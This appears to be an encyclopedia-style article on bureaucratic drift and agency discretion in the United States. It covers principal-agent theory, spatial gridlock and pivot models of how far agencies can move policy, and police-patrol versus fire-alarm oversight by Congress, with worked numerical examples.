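# Bureaucratic drift and agency discretion under divided political overseers

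## Agencies, their overseers and the problem of drift

Bureaucratic drift is the difference between the policy that lawmakers agreed on and the policy that a government agency carries out. The term comes from American political science and is part of a longer argument about who controls the administrative side of government. Legislatures pass statutes but leave agencies many of the decisions that determine a statute's effect, such as how much of a chemical a factory worker may breathe in or how airlines must maintain their planes. The officials who make these decisions are unelected. They answer to elected politicians and to courts, and these overseers often want different things.

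### Why legislatures delegate

Congress could in principle write all the details itself. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) compares it to a firm that can either make a part or buy it from a supplier. Detailed lawmaking takes time and technical knowledge that 535 legislators and their staff do not have, and bargaining in committees tends to load a bill with favours for particular districts. An agency has specialists who can gather data and adjust policy as conditions change, but Congress gives up some control by delegating to it. Epstein and O'Halloran expect legislators to delegate up to the point where the disadvantages of losing control balance those of doing the work themselves.

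Airline safety and tax law illustrate the trade-off in delegating to an agency. Legislators are glad to delegate airline safety because it is technical, politicians get little credit when planes land safely and a great deal of blame when one crashes, and Congress and the president want much the same outcome. Tax law also requires expertise, but Congress writes it in close detail because the power to grant an industry a tax break is politically valuable and hard to exercise through someone else.

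A less flattering motive for delegating is to avoid blame. McNollgast, in *The Political Economy of Law* (2005), draws on the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who argued that a detailed regulation is sure to antagonise someone, so legislators may prefer to let the agency take the blame while they take the credit. (McNollgast is the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, whose work comes up often in this subject.) A legislature with this motive may be able to control an agency but have little wish to do so.

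### Principals, agents and two kinds of drift

In 1987 McCubbins, Noll and Weingast proposed treating political control of agencies as a principal-agent problem, which economists had already studied in other settings. In such a problem, a principal hands over a task to an agent, who carries it out on the principal's behalf. Their later article, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), identifies the principal as the coalition that enacted the law, including the president who signed it, and the agent as the bureau that has to implement it.

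McNollgast argues that a principal loses out when three conditions hold together: the agent can act without first getting the principal's informed consent, the two want different things, and the principal cannot undo the agent's decision without some sacrifice. The agent's freedom to act first would do little harm if both had the same aims, and conflicting aims would hardly matter if the principal could reverse the decision without sacrifice.

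Correcting an agency usually takes considerable money and time because the agency knows more than its overseers. Terry Moe, quoted by Epstein and O'Halloran, observed that experts have their own interests in their careers and autonomy, and that legislators cannot know exactly what the experts are doing or why. McNollgast describes the problem more narrowly. Legislators can also get information from their staff, interest groups and the expert offices that work for Congress, so the agency has no monopoly on it. But collecting and checking information takes money and time, and some departures from the law are too small to be worth finding.

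Drift here concerns the content of policy, though some writers also use the word for an agency that works less hard than it should, which others call slack or shirking. Drift can start with a president or a committee chairman who presses the agency to change policy, as well as with the agency's own officials. McCubbins and his co-authors point out that once a law has passed, every member of the coalition that enacted it has a reason to press the agency for a better policy than the one he or she bargained for.

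Coalitional drift is a change in what lawmakers want after they have passed a law. The agency may then follow the wishes of a new majority over those of the majority that wrote the statute. In *A Race for the Regs*, MacDonald and McGrath describe a tension between guarding against this and guarding against bureaucratic drift. When one party holds both Congress and the presidency, lawmakers worry less that the president will steer the agency away from their bargain, so they can delegate broadly. But every such period ends, and whoever wins next inherits that broad authority. Lawmakers can protect themselves by specifying everything in the statute, which leaves little for a later government to redirect without passing a new law. Moe thought that they often did so, and that this harmed the public by leaving agencies too encumbered to do their jobs well.

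### The overseers and their levers

An agency has multiple principals when several overseers each have their own means of controlling it. An American federal agency answers to Congress, the president and the courts, and the two chambers of Congress can disagree.

Scholars sort controls on agencies by their timing. Lawmakers set ex ante controls before the agency acts. These include the agency's mandate, the procedures it must follow, the department that houses it and the number of political appointees. Ex post controls correct the agency after it has acted, through hearings, budgets, new laws or court rulings. Officials have a reason to avoid actions they expect to be punished, so ex post controls can affect behaviour even in years when nobody uses them.

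For an agency whose overseers disagree, it matters just as much how many of them must consent before a lever moves.

| Overseer | Lever | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | New or amended statute | House, Senate and president, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto |
| Congress | Budget cuts, or a rider that forbids spending on a particular rule | The same, since appropriations are statutes |
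| Congress | Hearings and investigations | Usually a single committee |
| President | Appointment of agency heads | The Senate, for most top posts |
| President | Removal of agency heads | Nobody else, where the law allows removal at will |
| President | Executive orders and review of draft regulations | Nobody else, within the limits of statute |
| Courts | Judicial review | Nobody else, but someone has to bring a case |

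Congress could once cancel an agency's decision more quickly through the legislative veto, which let both chambers, or under some statutes only one, act without the president's signature. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), counted it in 193 statutes. The Supreme Court struck it down a year later in *INS v. Chadha*, and since then Congress has had to pass an ordinary law to make a reversal binding.

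Hearings remain the tool that a committee can use alone, though scholars differ on why they influence agencies. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that hearings have a sizeable effect and that this effect depends on an implied threat of legislation. If he is right, hearings should have somewhat less effect when everyone knows that no bill can pass. McNollgast adds that, even without a threat of legislation, endless hearings and questionnaires can keep short-term political appointees from doing what they came to Washington to do.

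McNollgast finds the president's powers over agencies weaker in practice than they look on paper. An appointee still has to work within the statute, the budget and the required procedures, so a president can slow a programme down more easily than build one that Congress never authorised. At the time of that survey, the president could dismiss most senior officials, but not career civil servants or the political appointees who ran independent agencies. The Supreme Court ruled on the removal power again in 2026. Presidents also use regulatory review, in which the White House examines agencies' regulations. The Cato Institute, a think tank that wants Congress to create a counterpart, traces the practice to Richard Nixon and notes that presidents developed it without Congress. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, now carries out the reviews.

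Courts have less precise control, because a judge can throw out a rule but generally cannot write a better one in its place. A judge can throw out a rule if the agency went beyond its statute, skipped a required step or acted in a way that was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal phrase for a decision without adequate reasons.

### How an agency makes a rule

Most federal regulations go through a procedure that Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency first gives public notice that it is considering a rule, then invites evidence and objections from any interested party. Lawyers call this core of the process notice and comment. The agency must address the material it receives and show a reasoned link between the evidence and its decision. It then issues the final rule, which has the force of law. If the agency fails to follow the procedure, those affected by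 the rule can challenge it in court.

Congress can require further steps of a particular agency. When it gave the new Environmental Protection Agency charge of air pollution in 1970, it asked for few formalities. In 1977, after extensive debate in two successive Congresses, it required the agency to keep a fuller written record and to state its intentions and the basis for its decisions more clearly. McCubbins and his co-authors read the committee reports and floor debates on such changes and concluded that legislators cared about efficiency and fairness but also expected procedure to influence which interests would prevail. Procedure also gives Congress time to object, because an agency that must announce its plans and wait for comments cannot easily surprise Congress with a finished policy.

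### The belief that agencies ran free

Through most of the 1970s, scholars doubted that any of these controls worked well. According to Epstein and O'Halloran, most thought Congress influenced agencies less than the courts or organised interests did. These scholars' main evidence was that Congress seldom used its most obvious powers, such as cutting an agency's budget, rewriting its mandate or rejecting a president's nominee.

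The economist William Niskanen gave the belief a formal theory in 1971, which Bendor and Moe (1985) summarise in *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics*. In his theory, bureaucrats value larger budgets. They know what their services cost, which the legislature does not, and they know how much the legislature wants those services. They can also present their budget as a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose a service costs 60 million dollars and the legislature would pay up to 100 million rather than go without it. An agency that knows both figures can ask for nearly 100 million. The legislature will accept, because it knows only its own valuation and must choose between the offer and nothing. The agency can spend the difference on more output than anyone would have ordered at the true price, or on operating inefficiently.

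Bendor and Moe object that Niskanen's legislature is passive, since it never uses its substantial resources strategically. The theory also does not systematically consider the groups that an agency serves or regulates, because it assumes that the legislature already represents their demands. The result depends heavily on the take-it-or-leave-it offer. A legislature that could make a counter-offer or pay for an audit would not have to give up the whole 40 million.

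The political scientist James Q. Wilson reached a similar view of regulators in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) without such a model. In a passage that Weingast and Moran quote, he wrote that neither the White House nor Congress carefully controlled regulatory commissions, which worked with "substantial autonomy".

Weingast and Moran replied that the evidence could not support this conclusion. Congress would hold few hearings and approve budgets routinely if it had lost control of its agencies, but also if it controlled them so well that officials never went against its wishes. Epstein and O'Halloran call this difficulty observational equivalence, and it means that quiet oversight does not prove that control works either. Weingast and Moran's test case was the Federal Trade Commission, which had a reputation as the worst of the runaway agencies.

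### What disagreement might change

Much of this debate treated control as a matter between an agency and Congress, or even a single congressional committee. An agency with multiple principals, however, may gain freedom to pursue its own aims because they cannot agree on what to do about it. The usual example is divided government, in which different parties control the legislature and the executive, though two chambers controlled by the same party can also disagree.

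Discretion, the range of policies that an agency can choose without being overruled, has two sources, which writers on the subject do not always distinguish. Lawmakers write some of it, called delegated discretion, into the statute. Epstein and O'Halloran give the example of a farm law that lets officials set price supports anywhere between 60 and 90 per cent of parity, a benchmark for a fair farm price. If officials chose 95 per cent, a court could stop them, whatever the current Congress thought.

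The rest of an agency's discretion comes from the difficulty of correcting it by new legislation. Suppose a statute sets no clear limit, and the agency adopts a policy that the House and Senate dislike but the president prefers to the original bargain. The president will veto a bill to reverse it, and the policy will stand unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override. As McNollgast puts it more generally, an agency needs to keep only one veto player happy enough to escape correction by statute. It could have this freedom even if every overseer knew as much as its own experts.

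Disagreement between Congress and the president may reduce the authority an agency receives while making its use of that authority less likely to be reversed. Epstein and O'Halloran predict that Congress will delegate less when the president is from the other party, because it expects the president to influence how the agency uses its authority. The same disagreement makes it harder to pass a corrective law later. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger.

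Even when legislation is deadlocked, a court can void a rule, a committee can summon an administrator, and a president can replace one, all without agreement among the overseers. McNollgast argues that executive orders matter most as a source of presidential power when Congress is too divided to act. In those cases, any added discretion may go to the president's appointees, with little left for the agency's career officials.

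## Spatial models: how far an agency can move before it is overruled

A spatial model represents policies as points on a line and measures disagreement as distance. Since the 1980s, political scientists have used these models to work out how far an agency can move policy before its overseers will agree on a law to reverse it. The models leave out much of real politics, but they can show which disagreements among overseers give an agency room to move policy, and how much.

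### The gridlock interval

Kim (2005), in *Political Institutions and Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Regulatory Policy Process*, applies a simple spatial model to workplace safety. Policies lie on a line from no regulation, which we can call 0, to the strictest possible regulation, which we can call 100. Each actor has an ideal point, the policy he or she likes best, and prefers policies closer to that point. Someone whose ideal point is 50 likes 40 and 60 equally and prefers both to 65.

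Suppose that policy positions lie on a single line, with the House of Representatives at 30, the Senate at 50 and the president at 70, and that a new law needs the consent of all three. Each chamber has many members, but its median member can represent the chamber in this model. Half of the other members lie on either side of the median, so no proposal to move policy up or down can win a majority without the median member's vote.

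If current policy is 20, the House prefers anything between 20 and 40, since those policies are closer to 30. The Senate prefers anything between 20 and 80, and the president prefers anything above 20. All three therefore prefer any policy between 20 and 40 to the current one, and they will pass a law to replace it. Political scientists call these jointly preferred policies the win set.

If current policy is 45, the House wants to lower it while the Senate and president want to raise it. Every possible bill would leave at least one of them worse off, so the win set is empty and the policy stays. The same is true of every policy from 30 to 70. This range is the gridlock interval, the set of policies that no new law can replace. It runs from the lowest to the highest ideal point among the actors whose consent a law needs.

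### What an agency can hold

The agency acts first, under an existing law. Suppose the overseers' bargain put policy at 45 and the agency's ideal point is 85. If the agency set policy at 85, all three overseers would want something lower. The president, whose ideal point is 70, would sign any bill between 55 and 85, because 55 and 85 are equally far from 70. The House and Senate could therefore write a bill just above 55, and the agency would lose most of what it tried to gain.

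An agency that foresees this response will choose 70 instead. The House and Senate still want a lower policy, but the president will now veto any reduction. The agency has moved policy 25 points from the bargain, and no law will reverse it. More generally, an agency whose ideal point lies inside the gridlock interval can set policy there, and an agency whose ideal point lies outside should choose the nearest end of the interval. The table applies this rule to several cases.

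| Overseers' ideal points | Gridlock interval | Agency's ideal point | Policy it can hold | Drift from the bargain of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 30, Senate 50, president 70 | 30 to 70 | 85 | 70 | 25 |
| All three at 50 | 50 only | 85 | 50 | 5 |
| House 30, Senate 50, president 70 | 30 to 70 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| House 10, Senate 50, president 90 | 10 to 90 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| House 30, Senate 50, president 70, with a pivotal vote for an override at 60 | 30 to 60 | 85 | 60 | 15 |

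When all three overseers are at 50, the agency at 85 loses all its discretion. Policy still ends up 5 points from the original bargain, but this is coalitional drift, caused only by the overseers now wanting 50. An agency at 60 can already get its preferred policy when the overseers are at 30, 50 and 70, so it gains nothing if they move further apart.

The possibility of a veto override also reduces the agency's room to move policy. An override depends on the member whose vote completes the required two-thirds. If that member is at 60 and the agency sets policy at 70, the member will vote for any bill between 50 and 70, and the president's veto will fail. The agency does better to stop at 60. Hammond and Miller (1987), in *The Core of the Constitution*, reached the same conclusion about the American system as a whole, finding that two chambers and a presidential veto tend to make policy stable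 and that the override tends to undermine this stability, though the combined result is still likely to be stable.

The American states provide some evidence on overrides because they require different majorities to override a governor's veto. *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success* (2016) compares governors' budget requests with the budgets that legislatures passed between 1987 and 2011. Legislatures came closer to the governor's request in states where an override needed a larger majority. This supports the model's account of the executive's bargaining power, but it does not show that agencies gained any freedom.

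An agency's discretion depends on where the interval lies as well as how wide it is. Suppose an election replaces the House majority at 30 with one at 80. The overseers now disagree less, and the interval narrows by 10 points, from 30–70 to 50–80. Yet the agency at 85 gains discretion, because it can now hold policy at 80 instead of 70. An agency at 40 could choose its own ideal point before the election and now has to move up to 50.

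The model also implies that some overseers can change their views without affecting the agency. If the Senate moves from 50 to 65, the interval remains 30–70. A researcher who looked for a link between the Senate's views and the agency's policy would find none, even though no corrective law could pass without the Senate. Many statistical studies estimate each institution's influence separately and add the results. Kim argues that this design misses how institutions jointly constrain agencies.

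### An agency with many officials

Kim extends the model from an agency with a single ideal point to one whose officials each make some decisions of their own, as safety inspectors do when they visit factories. If inspectors' ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the gridlock interval is 30–70, three in ten would choose 30, three in ten would choose 70, and the other four would choose their own ideal points. Moving the interval changes the average strictness of enforcement, and widening it lets inspectors differ more from one another.

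Kim checked this with simulations that lowered the upper end of the interval in a thousand small steps, for agencies with different mixes of officials. When most officials wanted strict regulation, the average decision was more sensitive to the upper end of the interval, but decisions varied less with its width, because most of these officials were already constrained by that end. So officials who are far from all their overseers may gain little from a wider interval unless it widens in their direction.

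Kim then studied enforcement by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The level of enforcement mainly followed shifts in the overseers' positions, while the officials' independent choices depended on how far apart the overseers were. These results fit the model, but variation in enforcement is an indirect sign of the officials' freedom because it can also reflect differences between workplaces.

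### Committees that block bills

In Congress, a bill usually has to get through a committee before the whole chamber can vote on it. John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan's 1990 article *Congressional Influence on Bureaucracy* models this step. The agency sets a policy, and the committee decides whether to send a bill to the floor, where the chamber can amend it freely. The basic idea is that an agency may have little fear of legislation if its committee is sympathetic, according to Wikisum's *Congressional influence on administrative agencies*, a set of anonymous student notes on an earlier chapter by Ferejohn and Shipan.

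Suppose the committee's ideal point is 60 and the chamber median's is 40. The committee knows that the floor will amend any bill to 40, so it will block every bill as long as current policy is closer to 60 than 40 is, that is, between 40 and 80. An agency with an ideal point of 75 can therefore set policy at 75. An agency at 85 can set policy only as high as 80, assuming that the committee does nothing when it is indifferent. The safe range is twice as wide as the gap between the committee and the median, and it disappears if their ideal points are the same.

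This range includes policies that both the committee and the chamber would like to change. If policy is at 75, both would prefer 60. But the chamber cannot commit to leaving a bill at 60 once the committee releases it, and the committee prefers 75 to the 40 that would result. The agency has extra discretion, from 60 to 80, because the committee cannot trust the chamber to keep the bill at 60 and because their ideal points differ.

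The agency's safe range therefore depends heavily on whether the committee can still stop a bill after the floor has amended it. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, argued that committees often had this second veto because their members usually sat on the conference that settled the final text with the other chamber. A committee with this veto has less to fear from amendments. With policy at 75, it would accept any bill above 45, so the chamber would have to keep the amended bill above that limit. Such a bill would pass, and the committee's added power would shrink the agency's safe range from 40–80 to 40–60.

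Shipan's *Regulatory Regimes, Agency Actions, and the Conditional Nature of Congressional Influence* (2004) extends the committee model and shows that different overseers can constrain an agency at different times. If the committee moves to 20 while the median stays at 40, the committee will release a bill whenever the agency sets policy above 40. The floor will amend the bill to 40, so an agency at 85 cannot keep policy any higher than that. If the committee is instead at 60 and the agency at 75, the agency can set the policy it prefers, and Congress has no direct effect on its choice. The president may still influence the outcome by choosing the agency's leaders.

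Shipan's model leaves out the presidential veto. Wikisum's *Regulatory regimes, agency actions and the conditional nature of political influence* explains the omission as a way to keep the model simple. Adding a veto, however, can reduce the agency's freedom. Suppose the committee is at 60, the median is at 40, and the president is at 70 with a veto Congress cannot override. If the agency sets policy at 75, the president will sign only a bill between 65 and 75. Because the floor can no longer amend the bill down to 40, the committee will release it, and policy will fall to about 65. The agency can therefore hold only 70, whereas it could hold 75 without the veto.

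### Krehbiel's pivots

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) is about lawmaking in general, but its results apply to laws that would correct an agency. He treated Congress as a single chamber, placed policies on one line, and assumed that everyone knew everyone else's position. Committees and party leaders had no independent power in his model. The decisive actors were the president, the median legislator and two other legislators whom he called pivots.

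The veto pivot is the member whose vote completes the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. The filibuster pivot is the member whose vote completes the three-fifths that the Senate usually needs to end debate on a bill. Depending on their positions, these members can keep a policy in place even when a majority wants to change it.

In a simple example, 100 senators are spread evenly from 1 to 100, and the president is at 70. Senators who want to move policy down against the president's wishes need 67 votes to override a veto, so the senator at 67 is decisive. Those who want to move policy up with the president's support need 60 votes to end a filibuster, so the senator at 41 is decisive. The gridlock interval, where Congress can't change policy, is therefore 41–67. An agency that prefers 85 can set policy as high as 67 without being overruled.

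Now suppose the president is at 50, almost where the median senators are. Moving policy in either direction still takes 60 votes, so the interval is 41–60. An agency at 85 can keep policy at 60 even though the president and the middle of the Senate want the same thing. Krehbiel concluded that gridlock should be common under unified as well as divided party control, and that laws which do pass should usually win more than a bare majority. Divided government is therefore only a rough guide to how much room agencies have, because a supermajority rule lets some members block a law even when their party holds neither the presidency nor a majority in the chamber.

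### When policy has more than one dimension

Many agency decisions involve more than one dimension, such as how strict safety rules should be and how closely to inspect small firms. Hammond and Knott (1996), in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*, asked how much freedom an agency has in such cases when its overseers disagree. They concluded that it can choose any policy that the president and Congress cannot agree to overturn. Game theorists call the set of such policies the core, and the gridlock interval is its one-dimensional form.

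Suppose the House's ideal point is 30 for strictness and 40 for inspection of small firms, or (30, 40). The president's is (70, 40) and the Senate's is (50, 80). If each is a single actor with a veto, the policies they cannot overturn form a triangle with these three points at its corners. Any move from a point inside the triangle takes policy further from at least one corner, so at least one overseer will veto it.

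An agency at (50, 60) is inside the triangle and can have its own ideal point. An agency at (50, 10), which wants little inspection of small firms, can get no closer to its ideal point than (50, 40). The first agency's freedom depends on the Senate's disagreement about inspection. If the Senate were at (50, 40), the triangle would collapse into a line between the House and the president, and the agency at (50, 60) would also be limited to (50, 40). An overseer in the middle on one issue can therefore widen an agency's choices by taking an unusual position on another.

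Hammond and Knott proposed the size of the core as a measure of an agency's autonomy. Kim quotes them as concluding that "the president, House, and Senate collectively control the bureaucracy." Disagreement that stretches the veto holders' positions outwards cannot shrink the core. Adding a veto holder cannot shrink it either, and enlarges it only if the new holder lies outside the range already covered. But the size of the core measures only potential freedom, and the agency at (50, 10) gains nothing from the extra area between 40 and 80 on the inspection scale.

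Treating each chamber as a single point is also less safe in two dimensions. *The Spatial Model* (Miller 2014) reviews the classic result that a chamber has a stable majority choice in two or more dimensions only if its members' ideal points are balanced in a very particular way. Otherwise, every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy. The core may then be smaller than the triangle suggests. The president's ideal point stays in the core as long as Congress cannot override a veto, because the president would reject any change from that point.

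Hammond and Knott assumed that the statute gave the agency broad legal authority, and asked how much of that authority the agency could use without provoking a new law. Limits in the statute, such as the ceiling on farm price supports, would still bind the agency.

### When division frees an agency

An agency needs aims of its own to gain from its overseers' disagreement. In a study of bureaucratic autonomy, Caughey and co-authors require that an agency's goals differ from those of other actors and be coherent enough for its officials to share. The agency must also be able to put those goals into effect. It gains little from divided overseers if it would have chosen the original bargain anyway, or if its officials cannot agree on an alternative.

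Appointments make an agency's leaders less likely to have aims distinct from those of the politicians who choose them. Suppose the president at 70 and the Senate at 50 agree to appoint an administrator at 60. The administrator sets policy at 60, and no one can pass a law to change it. Policy has drifted 15 points from the bargain of 45, but the president and Senate chose the person who moved it. Kim quotes a 1989 article by Randall Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast that traces agency policy to politicians' preferences for this reason. In their account, the agency has an independent effect when an appointee turns out to want something other than what the appointers expected.

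The agency also has to know where its overseers stand. Suppose the agency at 85 is unsure whether the president is at 70 or 60. If it sets policy at 70 and the president is at 60, Congress and the president can agree on a bill that moves policy to 50. The agency then ends up 35 points from its ideal point, compared with 15 if the president is at 70. It can avoid this risk by choosing 60, which leaves it 25 points away in either case. If it cares only about average distance, it should choose 70 only when it thinks the president is more likely to be at 70 than at 60. Uncertainty can therefore make an agency cautious even when its overseers are far apart.

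Researchers face a similar problem when they test the theory, since they have to place agencies and politicians on the same scale. Clinton and co-authors (2012) developed a way to estimate the positions of individual officials and whole agencies that are directly comparable with those of politicians.

Researchers also have to decide whose positions count. Kim compares three accounts of Congress, in which the decisive actors are the median members of the two chambers, the committees or the majority parties. The same agency can appear free under one account and constrained under another. For example, if a committee at 20 has a real veto, an interval that would otherwise begin at 30 begins at 20. Kim suggests that the right account depends on how much public attention an issue receives and how sharply it divides the parties. This is plausible, but it leaves researchers some freedom to choose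 the account that fits their results.

Agencies may also be able to create disagreement among the people who oversee them. Napolio (2025), in *Executive Policymaking Coalitions, Veto Activation, and Collective Action*, studied dozens of agencies over 24 years and found that they make policy in coalitions when this helps protect it from Congress. These coalitions exploit legislative gridlock and committees' tendency to leave oversight to one another. In the simple model, overseers' positions and vetoes are fixed before the agency acts, but Napolio's findings suggest that agencies sometimes choose partners so that more vetoes apply.

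An agency has some discretion even when its overseers agree. Lawmakers who are short of time may leave a small change alone even if they all dislike it. If all three overseers prefer a policy at 50, and none will pass a bill for a gain of less than 10 points, the agency could set policy at almost 60 without being overruled. A researcher who attributed this discretion to disagreement would overstate the effect of having several overseers.

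### Levers that one overseer can pull alone

The gridlock interval protects an agency only from corrections that need joint consent. Failure to agree normally leaves an agency's policy in place, but much agency funding is annual and expires unless Congress and the president renew it. A single chamber can therefore threaten an agency's funding by withholding its consent.

Suppose an agency without money cannot enforce anything, so that policy falls to 0. The House at 30 would rather have a policy of 0 than one above 60. If its threat to defund the agency is believable, the agency at 85 can set policy no higher than 60, even though the gridlock interval still extends to 70. The Senate at 50 and the president at 70 cannot make the same threat, because each prefers any policy between 0 and 100 to no enforcement. An overseer who wants stricter enforcement also gains nothing by defunding the agency.

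In practice, Congress funds many programmes in the same bill, so blocking one agency's money may cut off others that the House wants to keep. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, points out that a legislature can give an agency only one budget, while individual committees have their own favours and punishments, such as helping an administrator or embarrassing him in public. Embarrassment can also make it harder for him to manage his staff and deal with other organisations.

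When each overseer can punish an agency separately, disagreement among them may reduce its freedom. Suppose that each will impose a painful punishment if policy is more than 25 points from its ideal point. The House, at 30, will tolerate policies from 5 to 55, the Senate, at 50, from 25 to 75, and the president, at 70, from 45 to 95. The agency can avoid all three punishments only by staying between 45 and 55. If all three overseers were at 50, it could choose anything from 25 to 75.

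This is the reverse of the result for new laws. Moving the overseers apart widened the gridlock interval from a single point to 40 points, but it narrowed the range of policies that neither would separately punish from 50 points to 10. If each overseer tolerated a difference of only 15 points, no policy would satisfy both the House and the president, and the agency would have to choose which to offend. In a 1981 study of OSHA that Kim quotes, Steven Kelman wrote that officials who wanted to be responsive could not tell which signal to follow, but that they could also play the president and the congressional committee against each other.

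Gailmard's model shows that several overseers can lose control of an agency even when they all value the same project, because each may leave the work of oversight to the others. The spatial models exclude this problem by assuming that everyone can see what the agency has done. Conflict among overseers is therefore one possible source of an agency's freedom, and its effect depends on how the overseers share their powers.

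An overseer with direct control over an agency can also take over its discretion. Suppose an agency is at 60 and the original overseers are at 30, 50 and 70. If correction requires a new law, the agency can keep policy at 60. If the president can also replace its head at will and installs someone at 70, policy moves to 70, and the House and Senate still cannot reverse it because the president disagrees with them. Policy is then further from the bargain of 45, and career officials who preferred 60 have lost their choice. To an outside observer, the agency's policy may look more independent of Congress than before.

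*Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies* finds that when Congress delegates a decision to an agency, executive review of the agency's rules can benefit both branches, because the agency may moderate its proposals to avoid intervention. In a hypothetical example, the legislature's ideal point is 50, the president's is 20 and the agency's is 85, and the president will intervene only if policy is above 55. The agency can avoid intervention by proposing 55, which is much closer to the legislature's ideal point than 85.

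## Models of monitoring and procedure: patrols, alarms and rules set in advance

The spatial models assume that overseers can see what an agency has done. Other models describe how overseers find this out, and how lawmakers can write rules in advance to reduce the need for monitoring.

### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984) distinguishes two forms of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's activities on their own initiative, for example through audits and routine hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up procedures that let affected people learn what the agency is doing and complain about it, and they step in when they receive a complaint.

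Patrols take up Congress's own time, while fire alarms leave most of the work of monitoring to the people who complain. Suppose an agency makes 200 decisions a year, 10 of them contrary to what Congress wanted, and committee staff can review 20. If the staff choose at random, they will find one of the ten on average. But the firms or patients who lose from a decision usually know about it. If the losers from half of the ten decisions complain, Congress will learn of five, and its staff can investigate them.

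McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators also have a political reason to prefer alarms. A patrol may turn up violations that trouble no voter, while a legislator who answers a complaint helps someone who may be grateful.

Congress may hold few hearings without neglecting its agencies if it relies on alarms. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, add that officials who expect an alarm may avoid the decisions that would set it off. Their argument fits Weingast and Moran's point about quiet oversight, but few hearings may also mean that people harmed by an agency have no way to complain.

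McCubbins and colleagues point out that an alarm works only if the agency believes its overseers can undo its decision or punish it. When overseers disagree, a group may easily find one who sympathises, but that overseer cannot pass a corrective law alone. Hall and Miler (2008) add that good procedures reduce the need for legislators to intervene but do not remove it. Someone in Congress still has to decide that a complaint is worth the effort. When Hall and Miler wrote, scholars knew far less about those decisions than about the procedures.

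### When an alarm is believable

Both the groups that complain and the agencies that answer them have their own interests. Some scholars concluded that experts would always mislead legislators, so delegating a decision meant giving it up. Others assumed that oversight would prevent this. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) instead modeled when legislators can learn enough to control an agency and when delegation amounts to abdication.

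In *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, the law professor Michael Asimow (1994) discusses a companion article by the same two scholars. He writes that they thought oversight could be useful even when both the agency and its critics might lie. Legislators can learn more when lying carries a penalty, when someone can verify what they hear, and when the agency must give something up to act.

Penalties and checks together deter false complaints. Suppose a trade group would gain 20 million dollars if Congress reversed a rule, and would lose 30 million in reputation and future access if Congress caught it making a false complaint. If checks expose half of all false complaints, and an exposed complaint achieves nothing, the group would lose 5 million on average by lying, so it has no reason to lie. If checks expose only one false complaint in five, it would gain 10 million on average, and Congress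 should be suspicious. The group breaks even when checks expose 40 per cent.

When an action takes effort, Congress can learn about an agency's plans by seeing it act, even if no one makes a statement. Suppose policy is at 50 on the 100-point line, the agency's ideal point is 85, and writing a new rule is worth the effort to the agency only if it moves policy at least 10 points toward that ideal. Legislators who see the agency start on a rule can infer that it plans to move policy to at least 60. If writing rules took no effort, the agency might be planning a change of only one point.

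Asimow found Lupia and McCubbins unclear about which penalties they meant agencies to face for lying. His own list includes reversal by a court, bad publicity, a hostile hearing, a ban on spending and the loss of all funding. Disagreement among overseers makes the penalties that require a new law less credible, but does not affect the others.

An alarm can also mislead even when it is accurate. Cameron and Gordon describe a 2003 analysis by the economist Canice Prendergast of agencies that hand out benefits. Clients complain when an official refuses them a benefit, but not when they receive one they do not deserve, so an official who wants to avoid complaints has a reason to grant too many.

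Groups with extreme views can make alarms useless by raising them too often. Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec found this problem in a 2014 model of judges who alert a higher court to their colleagues' decisions, and the same logic applies to agencies. Suppose Congress thinks a reversal is worth the effort only if an agency has moved policy by more than 20 points, but an interest group complains about every move of more than 5. If most moves are small, Congress may do best to ignore the group, which lets the agency make large moves too.

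### Oversight without complaints

*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) used new data on congressional oversight and concluded that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) also note that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies. Much of this monitoring is routine work that no particular complaint prompts. For example, an agency may have to certify that it has met a condition before it spends money. Congress would be expected to do little of this patrolling if alarms take far fewer resources than patrols.

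This is a problem for the strong claim that legislators act only when someone complains. It is less of a problem for the claim that alarms take less effort than patrols, because Congress may rely on alarms for most decisions and still patrol where nobody is likely to complain. Researchers also find it hard to distinguish the two forms using hearing records, since a hearing that looks routine may have begun with a private call from a lobbyist.

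A more serious objection is that some groups can raise the alarm more easily than others. If a rule costs ten firms 5 million dollars each, every firm has a reason to hire lawyers, but if the same 50 million dollars is spread across ten million people, each loses 5 dollars and hardly anyone will read the rule. Asimow expects the standard procedures to help whichever groups are best organised when the agency proposes a rule. McCubbins and colleagues suggest that Congress can reduce this problem by giving an agency money to do its own research and to help poorly organised groups take part. Without such funding, an agency may have considerable freedom to impose small losses on many people, even if its overseers all agree with one another.

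### Two overseers who want the same thing

Gailmard leaves disagreement out of his model to isolate the effect of an agency having more than one overseer. In it, two legislative committees value the same project. His example is a customs programme to protect the integrity of agricultural imports, which could benefit both the agriculture committees and the intelligence committees, which worry about terrorism.

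The project's cost depends partly on conditions outside the agency's control and partly on how hard the agency works to save money. The committees see only the total, so if the agency spends 56 million dollars, they cannot tell whether it worked hard on a difficult project or made little effort on a simple one. Each committee can offer the agency its own rewards, but these take time to provide.

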